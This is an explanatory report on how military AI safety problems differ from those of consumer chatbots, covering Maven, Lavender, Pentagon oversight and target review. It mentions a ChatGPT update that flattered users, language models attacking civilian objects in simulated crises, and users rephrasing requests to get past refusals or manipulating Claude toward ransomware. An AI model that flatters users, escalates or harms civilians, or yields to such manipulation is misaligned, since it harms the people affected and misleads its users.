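# Military AI and consumer AI: how the safety problems differ, and whether safety researchers should work with militaries

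## What militaries use AI for, and how consumer AI is kept safe

Military artificial intelligence is any AI that armed forces use, from software that drafts letters to drones that pick their own targets. Some of it comes from arms makers and does one job. A growing share comes from the companies behind consumer chatbots and runs on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and act through software tools. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In late 2026, an American soldier and an American student may be using versions of the same frontier model.

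People disagree about whether military use of AI creates safety problems that consumer use does not. Two supposed differences get most of the attention. One is the accountability gap, in which serious harm occurs and nobody can fairly or practically hold any person or institution responsible. The other is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. How much weight each deserves depends on the use, because "military AI" covers uses that have very little in common.

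### Four kinds of military use

Office work is the military use of AI that involves the most people. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini was available first. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models followed in August 2026. The department promised "a familiar commercial experience", and a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave travel forms as an example of what staff would use AI for. The portal's models are cleared for sensitive but not classified data.

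The Defense Department's use of generative AI has grown quickly. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using it when the second Trump administration began. By September 2026, he said, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) also reported Mazol's plan to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure from another official. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but either would make this one of the largest workplace deployments of chatbots anywhere.

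In intelligence analysis and planning, staff officers study the ground and the enemy, work out several possible courses of action, compare them in wargames or simulations, and present them to a commander, who picks one. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design that would automate much of this sequence. They warn that if the early estimate of what the enemy will do is poor, every plan based on it will be poor too. Thunderforge, a program already in use, has brought AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) to the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. It is run by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and the agents do mission planning and simulation, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Militaries also use smaller tools. During the 2026 war with Iran, technologists working alongside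 US Transportation Command staff prototyped dozens of apps, some of them AI bots (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

Militaries use AI more directly in violence through decision-support systems for targeting, which are software that proposes targets, assessments or plans to a person who makes the decision. The main American example is the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, which combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 after the Iran war began, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets the software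 proposed, how long anyone spent checking each one, or how many were mistakes.

Those details matter because the person who approves a strike has legal duties. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs whom and what armed forces may attack, and how. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software can give the person making that judgment figures to consider, but it can also weaken the judgment through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

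An autonomous weapon goes further, selecting and attacking targets without further human action once someone activates it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the Russian Lancet as an example. The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Russia has used it widely in Ukraine, and it reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting. There is little firmer public information about this, partly because autonomy can be a setting. The same munition may need a human's approval to attack on one mission but not on the next.

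The definition may also be too broad. Critics of a similar one that the United States submitted to the United Nations noted that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which are not usually considered AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore prefer to classify systems by whether they depend on modern machine learning, with the unpredictability that brings, and whether that learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force. Their criteria put Maven and Israel's Lavender, which both support human decisions, in the same class as an attack drone. This makes sense for a regulator who wants to cover every dangerous system. It is less helpful for working out who is responsible for a wrongful strike, where it matters a great deal whether a person approved that particular target. This report therefore keeps decision-support systems and autonomous weapons separate.

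On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the services. Hegseth said the war in Ukraine showed that no single type of drone wins wars and that the side that adapts fastest has the advantage. The command would therefore combine purchasing with operations and let troops and engineers revise equipment together. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives October 1, 2027 as the target date. The motive is partly defensive. Two weeks earlier, Harper (2026), in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, quoted the chairman, General Dan Caine, telling American forces to assume that enemy autonomous systems will hunt them.

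As of early December the command does not exist, and creating it requires an act of Congress. The planning team intends to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of the year and to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, also noted that, according to the team's memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. Despite its name, the command would deal with uncrewed systems in general, including many that humans pilot remotely and that are not autonomous weapons.

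A single product can combine the four uses. Maven began in targeting, and Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that it now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Militaries can also use commercial models for targeting. Park and colleagues cite reports that Claude, which the AI company Anthropic also sells to the public, was used inside Maven to help analyze intelligence and rank potential targets.

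### The layers around a consumer chatbot

No single device keeps a consumer chatbot safe. Several partial ones do, and each is there because the others leak.

The outermost safeguard, on paper, is the usage policy, the supplier's rules on what customers may do with its models. A typical policy forbids weapon-making, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. The policy can't prevent misuse by itself, but it gives the supplier grounds to close an account. Large customers can negotiate the terms. The Pentagon has pushed for any-lawful-use clauses, which let the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. A dispute over this kept Claude off GenAI.mil.

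Developers next train the model. They collect many requests, including harmful ones, and have people or other models grade the answers. They then adjust the model to produce more of the answers the graders preferred, such as a refusal when someone asks how to build a bomb. This is one part of alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers or users intend. The training creates only a strong tendency, and people can often get around it by rephrasing a request cleverly. OpenAI has also trained models to give "safe completions", in which the model offers whatever help it can within safe limits instead of simply refusing.

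Before release, the company runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Testers try to trick the model into giving dangerous help, measure how often they succeed, and send back the worst cases to be used in further training. They can only test for what they think of, so they will miss some of what several hundred million users try.

Suppliers keep monitoring consumer chatbots for abuse after release. A chatbot usually runs on computers that the supplier owns or rents, so the company can scan conversations for signs of misuse. Anthropic has caught people manipulating Claude into helping with ransomware campaigns, as Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, mentions in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*.

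The remaining layers lie outside the company. Users report failures in public, which is sometimes enough to get them fixed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days, after people posted examples of it flattering them absurdly. Lawsuits are slower. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. Regulators can act before a court does. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 and let it return about a month later, after OpenAI changed how it informed users about their data. In all these cases, people outside the company could see what had gone wrong and were free to talk about it.

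### Risks of the technology and risks of the mission

Some safety risks of military AI are common to all AI. CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, built a 2019 report around the distinction between these general risks and those of particular military applications, by which it meant autonomy and decision aids. Its example of a general risk was bias, since a model that learns a skewed pattern from its data has the same fault in a bank as on a ship. CNA advised the Navy to work on such technical faults with industry and universities. For the risks of autonomy, its example of a mission risk, it looked to the armed forces themselves, who can run experiments, do research and develop concepts for using a system safely and effectively.

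CNA also distinguished safety from ethics, using "safety" to mean avoiding bad operational outcomes such as civilian casualties, friendly fire and accidental escalation. Preventing these requires engineers and operators more than ethicists. CNA found that the department had so far taken more concrete steps on ethics than on safety.

The division is useful because it ties each risk to whoever can reduce it, but the categories overlap. In an example from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a targeting model trained on images of forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Poor performance on unfamiliar data is one of the most general faults in machine learning, yet only a military has the desert, the vehicles and a reason to test the model on them. The report also predates the chatbots. When the same commercial model can be used to produce both a travel form and a list of targets, a general fault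 such as confidently inventing a fact can affect both, and the harm it does depends on the task.

### Three tests for a separate field

A good case for treating military AI as a distinct area of safety would rest on whether it fails differently from consumer AI, whether people notice and correct its failures differently, and whether those failures need different remedies. High stakes alone do not make it distinct, because medicine and aviation have high stakes too.

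Military AI fails differently from consumer AI only if its failures are more than ordinary errors with worse results. The desert vehicles example is an ordinary error. A better candidate, also from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, is an armed border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or advises doing so. The harm comes from how the rival state reacts, and nothing comparable happens when a chatbot gets a recipe wrong. The example is hypothetical, so it shows that such failures are possible but not how often they happen.

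Whether a mistake gets corrected depends on who finds out about it. The people hit by a mistaken strike may be dead, and the survivors may never learn that software played a part, so official openness matters more. Recent signs of it are mixed at best. The Pentagon AI office that supports Maven became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have since urged the office to share more with the public, as it did under its old name.

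Eoyang's Defense One essay suggests that military AI needs somewhat different safeguards from consumer AI, because training that discourages users from killing people makes little sense in an organization whose work includes killing. But Eoyang warns against removing such limits without replacing them, since a military has its own dangers to guard against, such as a disgruntled insider who asks a model how to evade security and sell secrets. The system might block some requests, redirect its answers to others, and immediately alert the user's commanders to a few. These alerts have a rough consumer counterpart in ChatGPT's parental controls, which can notify a parent when a teenager shows signs of acute distress.

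A use can meet one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose a chatbot on a top-secret network makes exactly the mistakes it makes everywhere else, but its supplier cannot read the conversations. The mistakes and their fixes are familiar, but the supplier has lost one of the main ways of discovering the mistakes.

When a soldier uses ChatGPT on GenAI.mil to draft an email, the model may invent a detail, just as it might for any office worker. The soldier or the recipient will probably spot it, and whatever OpenAI does to reduce invention in its consumer product should help here too. There is some extra exposure to foreign hackers, which banks and power companies also face. By all three tests, this is close to consumer use. The safety problem therefore depends on how the AI is used rather than which institution uses it, and it varies even within office work. Pentagon officials have used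 the same portal to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), and an invented detail in one of those could mislead the people who oversee the military.

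## Why market, legal and public pressure correct military AI less

Companies that sell AI to consumers can lose customers, be sued for damages or have regulators pull the product. Armed forces and their suppliers have much less to fear from any of these. They have their own checks, including some that no chatbot goes through, and these partly make up for the weaker outside pressure.

### Normal and abnormal technology

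In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain how civilian pressure works. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Organizations try a system on minor tasks first, and if it misbehaves, they shut it down or redesign it before using it for anything important.

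Steamboat owners, meatpackers and garment makers all once competed by skimping on safety, because other people paid for the accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this ended when regulation made the companies pay, and they give self-driving cars as a modern example. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its license, which was a big part of why it fell behind. Social media companies have felt less pressure, because it is very hard to show that a particular feed harmed a particular teenager, while people can usually tell which car hit a pedestrian. On this account, correction depends on tracing a harm to a product and making someone pay for it, and has little to do with goodwill.

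Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, citing classified capabilities and "unique dynamics", but their argument about rivalry between countries suggests why their optimism would not carry over to it. They see no clear reason for countries to race each other into unsafe civilian AI, because a country that regulates it badly mostly suffers the accidents itself. This applies less to armies, whose accidents often happen in other countries.

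*Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) addresses military AI, the case they set aside. Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, wrote the March essay in a personal capacity. The essay first argues that rivalry pushes militaries to buy AI early. A hospital loses little by waiting a year for better software, and a doctor who relies on an unproven tool risks a lawsuit. But a general who waits may face an enemy that already uses AI. Nobody knows yet how much AI will help in a war, so each side prepares for the possibility that the other side's AI works.

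The Pentagon has turned this reasoning into policy. The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on January 9 in which Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Suppliers must get their newest models to the troops within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any non-statutory requirement, and officials must remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed. Sullivan points out that nobody can give private industry such an order, since each company decides when to adopt a technology.

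The strategy can help find faults, because operators are to try systems in the field and send back comments in days instead of years, as good software companies do. But Hegseth wants to measure speed of deployment, amount of use, effect on the mission and the "objectivity" of a model's answers. The public text does not call for counting mistaken strikes or civilian deaths.

That omission fits Sullivan's next point, that other people suffer for the military's errors. Brave1, a defense technology accelerator backed by the Ukrainian government, runs a program called Test in Ukraine, in which foreign arms companies try out their products at the front. The companies get performance data from combat, and if a product fails, Ukrainian soldiers and nearby civilians bear the consequences. The head of Brave1 has advertised that companies don't have to wait months for testing permits.

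Sullivan calls such a program unthinkable in civilian life, which goes a little far. Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as beta testers, and the other drivers on the road did not agree to take part. Ukraine also has its own reason to accept the risk, because Ukrainians also die when a weapon arrives a year late. The essay's financial example is even weaker. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so that no single failure would hurt it much. At worst this wastes taxpayers' money, and having four suppliers makes it easier to drop a bad one. The example from Gaza is much stronger. Commanders judge proportionality one strike at a time, so software that finds more lawful targets can raise total civilian deaths without anyone breaking the law.

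The last reason is secrecy. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but after an air strike, often nobody can establish what was true. Sullivan cites military research that traced about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, with confirmation bias (seeing what one expects) as a recurring cause. Those errors were mostly human, but an institution that prefers to record its decisions as correct will do the same for decisions that software shaped. Classification also keeps outside researchers away from the data, and state secrets rules and limits on suing the government keep most cases out of court.

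Secrecy is the most important of the three factors because it also cancels any benefit from rivalry. Competition should put a military that buys bad software at a disadvantage, but this can only happen quickly if somebody finds out that the software is bad.

### One faulty product in a hospital and in an army

A civilian failure shows where each kind of pressure acts. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That is an excellent clue in old records, because doctors who suspect sepsis prescribe antibiotics, but it is nearly useless on the ward, where the tool is meant to alert doctors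 before they suspect sepsis.

A military tool could have the same fault. A tool that ranks vehicles by how likely they are to be carrying enemy fighters might use the hours a drone has spent watching each vehicle as an input. Analysts send drones after vehicles they already suspect, so this input predicts the right answer well in the old records. In use, the tool would give high scores to whatever the drones happen to be watching.

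Testing before sale misses the fault in both the hospital tool and the military one, because the test data contains the same misleading clue. Once the tools are in use, hospital staff learn within days which patients had sepsis, from laboratory results and the course of the illness, but a military unit may have only video of a burning vehicle. If no one can check who was inside, staff may record the strike as a success, and developers may train the next version of the tool on that record.

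Outsiders exposed the problems with Epic's tool. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan compared its predictions with patient outcomes at their own hospital and published the result, and Epic later reworked the model. A hospital that reads the study can switch the tool off, and a competitor can advertise better numbers. Nobody outside government could do a similar study with strike records. Evaluators with security clearances could, but they could not publish it, and a second unit using the same tool might never hear what they found.

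The law also treats the two failures differently. A patient's family can ask for the medical records and hire a lawyer, but the family of someone who died in the vehicle may not know that the tool exists, and legal immunities would block most lawsuits they could bring. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some diagnostic software, though it had not reviewed Epic's tool before hospitals began using it. No independent regulator has that power over targeting software.

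Civilian correction can also be slow. Hundreds of hospitals had Epic's tool before the Michigan study appeared. Correction can be slower still when the user is a government and the victims have little money. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to pick childcare benefit claims for closer checks, as part of a fraud hunt in which it wrongly pursued thousands of families for years. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The case is also a reason to doubt Sullivan's remark that governments seem unwilling to trust comparable systems with civil benefits.

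The army would very quickly correct errors in which the tool misses a threat. If the tool gave a low score to a truck full of fighters who then ambushed a patrol, the survivors would complain the same day to a commander who can order everyone to stop using the tool.

### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

Regulators don't oversee military AI, partly because lawmakers kept them out. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest AI law in the world. It places its strictest duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These makers must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and report serious incidents to the authorities.

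Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private company. The preamble justifies it on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

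The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The act still covers a system sold for both civilian and military use, and it covers a system built for an army if the police later use it. A company that sells a chatbot across Europe therefore keeps its duties under the act even if it also sells the chatbot to a military, but a version that it makes only for defense ministries is exempt.

The first reason concerns who has power under the treaties, and it is hard to dispute. The second is only partly convincing. International law restricts attacks, but it doesn't require a software supplier to keep technical records or report malfunctions to an outside authority, duties that help people discover faults. Whether a military system is subject to similar duties depends on the government that owns it.

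### The checks that militaries have instead

The oldest substitute is legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether troops can aim it at a specific military target, and whether it causes needless suffering. They do this before the weapon can hurt anyone, while chatbots face no such test of their basic lawfulness before launch.

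Weapons reviews fit AI badly. Software that recommends targets is not obviously a weapon, so a government can argue that it needs no review. A review also approves a particular product, which suits a rifle that stays the same for years, but the Pentagon wants to replace its commercial AI models every time a supplier releases a new one. Governments rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are.

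The Pentagon also applies Directive 3000.09 to autonomous weapons. The directive was issued in November 2012 to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the weapon must pass realistic tests. Senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

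The directive has never banned autonomous weapons. In January 2023 the Biden administration revised it but left its core unchanged, according to a Pentagon statement in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The new version came with a flowchart and a working group to guide projects through review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision was probably "meant to give a green light" to project managers, who now knew how to get approval. The review can still be a good safeguard, because people are less likely to avoid a review they know how to pass.

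On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive again. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also orders a yearly review, the first fixed schedule the directive has had. A press release from the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, quotes the purpose as being to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger to American troops and allies if a new version shortens testing or limits human judgment. He also asked how the update would guard against the risks of using targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, according to *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026).

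The memorandum has mixed effects. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it demands, among other things, that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A yearly review could also help, since the 2023 text is older than most of today's AI agents. A legal duty to report failures to someone outside the Pentagon would change the most, and the next defense secretary could not rewrite it as they could a directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and to share details of its safety tests with Congress. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

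Test ranges give the military an advantage over chatbot companies. Testers place the targets themselves, so they know exactly what the system should find, and they can jam its radio, blind its camera and try again. Since 1983 the Pentagon has also had a testing office that reports to Congress on major weapons, although Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. But tests on a range don't include an enemy who is trying to win. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that if engineers keep adjusting a weapon until it passes in a temperate European landscape, they may make it worse in the tropics, even if its original training included tropical images.

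Armed forces can also punish people in ways that software companies can't punish their users. A soldier who ignores the rules for a system can lose rank or go to prison. NSPM-11 makes commanders at every level personally accountable, but the Small Wars Journal summary lists their duties as keeping AI from censoring speech, embedding ideological bias or enabling unauthorized surveillance. That passage doesn't mention mistaken strikes, though ordinary military law can still apply to them. Discipline works best against carelessness and disobedience. Punishing crews who followed the rules and trusted a faulty tool would not fix the tool.

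### How far the Pentagon follows its own tenets

The Pentagon's broadest internal checks are its tenets of responsible AI, which the deputy defense secretary set out in a May 2021 memo. The six tenets cover governance, troops' trust in the AI they use, buying and maintaining systems, project requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and workforce training. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. Part of the purpose from the start was to bring systems into use faster, since the department expected responsible AI to overcome people's hesitancy, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026.

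The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten parts of the department, from the Army to Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials for four of the projects said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. In military purchasing, requirements state what a product must do, so a supplier could meet every requirement of those four projects without doing what the tenets recommend.

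Officials for three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after fielding, while officials for the other seven expected monitoring. Six projects had identified risks in operational use. The other four had not, which could mean that they were safe or that their teams hadn't looked hard enough. However, nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

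These answers don't show that anyone broke rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, says in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Some projects were also at an early stage. GAO warns that the ten projects can't represent the full set of at least 378. The survey ran from June to August 2025, several months before Hegseth's strategy, so it can't show the effects of the order to hurry.

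The evidence on the people overseeing the tenets is firmer because it doesn't depend on a sample. The Responsible AI Division had permission to fill ten posts but had filled only three by February 2026. Officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest while its parent office was reorganizing. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components said they had problems during that time that it could have helped solve. According to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished in April 2026.

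Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) highlights two responses to the survey that concern secrecy. The Marine Corps said that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent. The Marine Corps response is more worrying, because the department most needs its own tools to work on classified systems, which the public and the press can't see into.

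The GAO review is also evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Sullivan. Auditors gained access, asked difficult questions and published the answers. But the audit took two years, and GAO can only make recommendations. The Pentagon accepted both of them, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had carried out neither by October 22.

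### The military's own interest in reliable systems

Militaries have strong reasons to want AI that works, even without outside pressure. A drone that hits the wrong target wastes its warhead and may reveal its crew's position, and the next mistake could kill friendly troops. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as operationally effective AI. If Daniels is right, the weakness of markets and courts matters less than Sullivan thinks, because militaries already want what regulators would require.

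The US Navy's submarine program supports this view. In 1963 the USS Thresher sank with all 129 people aboard. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program that certifies every part that keeps water out of the hull or helps a flooding submarine surface, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. No competitor or regulator forced the Navy to act, but the loss was impossible to overlook, and everyone who died was in the Navy or working for it.

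The US Navy's torpedoes in the Second World War are a less comforting example. The Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep, and its detonators often failed. The Navy badly wanted working torpedoes, but to save money it had hardly ever fired one with a live warhead in peacetime. When submarine crews complained, the bureau responsible for the weapon tended to blame them. The faults were not fixed until the autumn of 1943, almost two years after the United States entered the war.

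Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect AI to make this kind of failure more common. They agree that unreliable AI weapons threaten military effectiveness, which gives commanders a reason to care. But modern AI can fail when conditions change in ways a person would consider irrelevant, and engineers often can't tell what a model is relying on by examining its internals. Peacetime tests may therefore miss the fault, leaving even a commander who wants a reliable system unaware of the problem. No binding standards specify what those tests must cover.

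Even a military that knew about every error would have less reason to correct some than others, because it doesn't suffer equally from them all. Soldiers die when the vehicle-ranking tool misses a truck full of fighters, but when it flags a family car, the military loses a missile and perhaps some local goodwill, and may never learn of the mistake. A commander who has to choose between these errors has an obvious reason to prefer the second. The law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and requires care to avoid harming them, and many officers take that duty very seriously. But they have to fulfill it against their own side's interests, often without any feedback on their mistakes.

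The military's own interest should therefore be a good safeguard for logistics software, whose users notice when spare parts don't arrive, and a fairly good one for a drone that might attack its own side. It is weakest for targeting tools used where no friendly forces are on the ground to see the result. Sullivan wants the law to apply to these tools earlier, with duties on how developers design them and stronger review before anyone uses them. That is the right stage for the law to act, since so little correction comes afterward. But reviews before use take time, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive any that Congress has not written into law.

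## How people review targets that AI proposes

Because little is corrected after a strike, a lot depends on the person who approves it. Armed forces that use AI for targeting say that the software advises and a human decides. Even where that is true, how much the human adds depends on the time and information available. Reviewers can catch many mistakes if they have half an hour and a second source of information, but very few if they have 20 seconds and the same data the software used.

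### From data to strike

The US military divides targeting into six phases. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists them as the commander's objectives, target development, the choice of weapons, the decision, the mission and an assessment of the results. AI matters most in target development, when staff find possible targets and confirm that they are lawful.

AI proposes targets using data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven combined these data into one picture of the battlefield during that war. Some of the data may be old or belong to the wrong person. For example, a cousin may now be carrying a fighter's phone. Human Rights Watch (2024) questioned whether the cell tower data behind an Israeli tool for monitoring evacuations was accurate enough for military decisions.

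Software then scores the data, for example by estimating whether a shape is a missile launcher or whether a person belongs to an armed group. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell to less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats these figures, though Maven has changed a great deal since they were published.

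The scores feed into a ranked list. After Maven gained access to Claude in late 2024, commanders could list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance. Errors in a ranking are hard to identify, and different models can produce very different rankings. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose actions in 90 simulated crises. All three sometimes attacked civilian objects, with an average of 3.47 attacks per simulation for Llama and 0.90 for Gemini. The study used ordinary versions of models that are now old, so its figures are weak evidence about Maven. But the gap between the models suggests that the choice of supplier affects the risk to civilians.

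Next, a human reviewer compares the proposed target with other intelligence, and a military lawyer checks that it is lawful and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Both may rely on a file that someone else prepared. If the file describes a school as an unoccupied military building, the expected civilian harm will be close to zero and the strike will appear to pass the proportionality test. To prevent such errors, the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to presume that a school is civilian in cases of doubt, but the presumption doesn't help if nobody doubts the file's description.

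A strike can also go wrong because people move between approval and impact. Analysts assess the damage afterward, often from the air, and may record a mistaken strike as a success. Klare reports that the combined Maven and Claude system could review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so that error can affect the next list before anyone on the ground has counted the dead.

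Sometimes the facts about a strike take years to come out, or never do. On the night in 2019 when US special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that the US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

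### How a fairly accurate system can be mostly wrong

Reviewers can have many errors to catch, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100,000 people live in an area and 2,000 of them are fighters. A system scores everyone and flags 90% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else. Reviewers then check the flags, catch half of the errors and never reject a real fighter.

| Stage | Fighters | Other people | Share who are fighters |
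|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Flagged by the system | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| Left after human review | 1,800 | 2,450 | 42% |

The system classifies about 95% of the population correctly, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. Yet nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong, because civilians so outnumber fighters that even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If reviewers catch half of the false flags, most of the people left on the list are still not fighters. For 90% of the list to be right, reviewers would have to catch 4,700 of the 4,900 false flags.

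The share of flagged people who are fighters depends heavily on whom the system scores, so an accuracy figure means little unless the population is also given. If other intelligence had already narrowed the population to a group in which half were fighters, about 95% of the people the same system flagged would be fighters.

Checking 100 flags takes 33 minutes at 20 seconds each and 50 hours at 30 minutes each. For all 6,700 flags in the example, ten analysts working ten-hour days would need less than four hours at the faster pace and more than a month at the slower one. A commander who has bought software to speed up targeting is unlikely to wait a month. In 2024 an American operator told Bloomberg that Maven made it possible to sign off on 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which cuts the time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds.

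### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli military used two decision-support systems in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender deals with people. The military acknowledges using both kinds of tool but disputes accounts of what Lavender does and how officers used it.

The allegations come mainly from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and the list of potential targets reached as many as 37,000 people at one point. Fortune (2024) repeated these claims but said it could not verify them. In an excerpt in Longreads (2024), one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man,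 and called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp". The investigation alleged that the officers did this despite knowing that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

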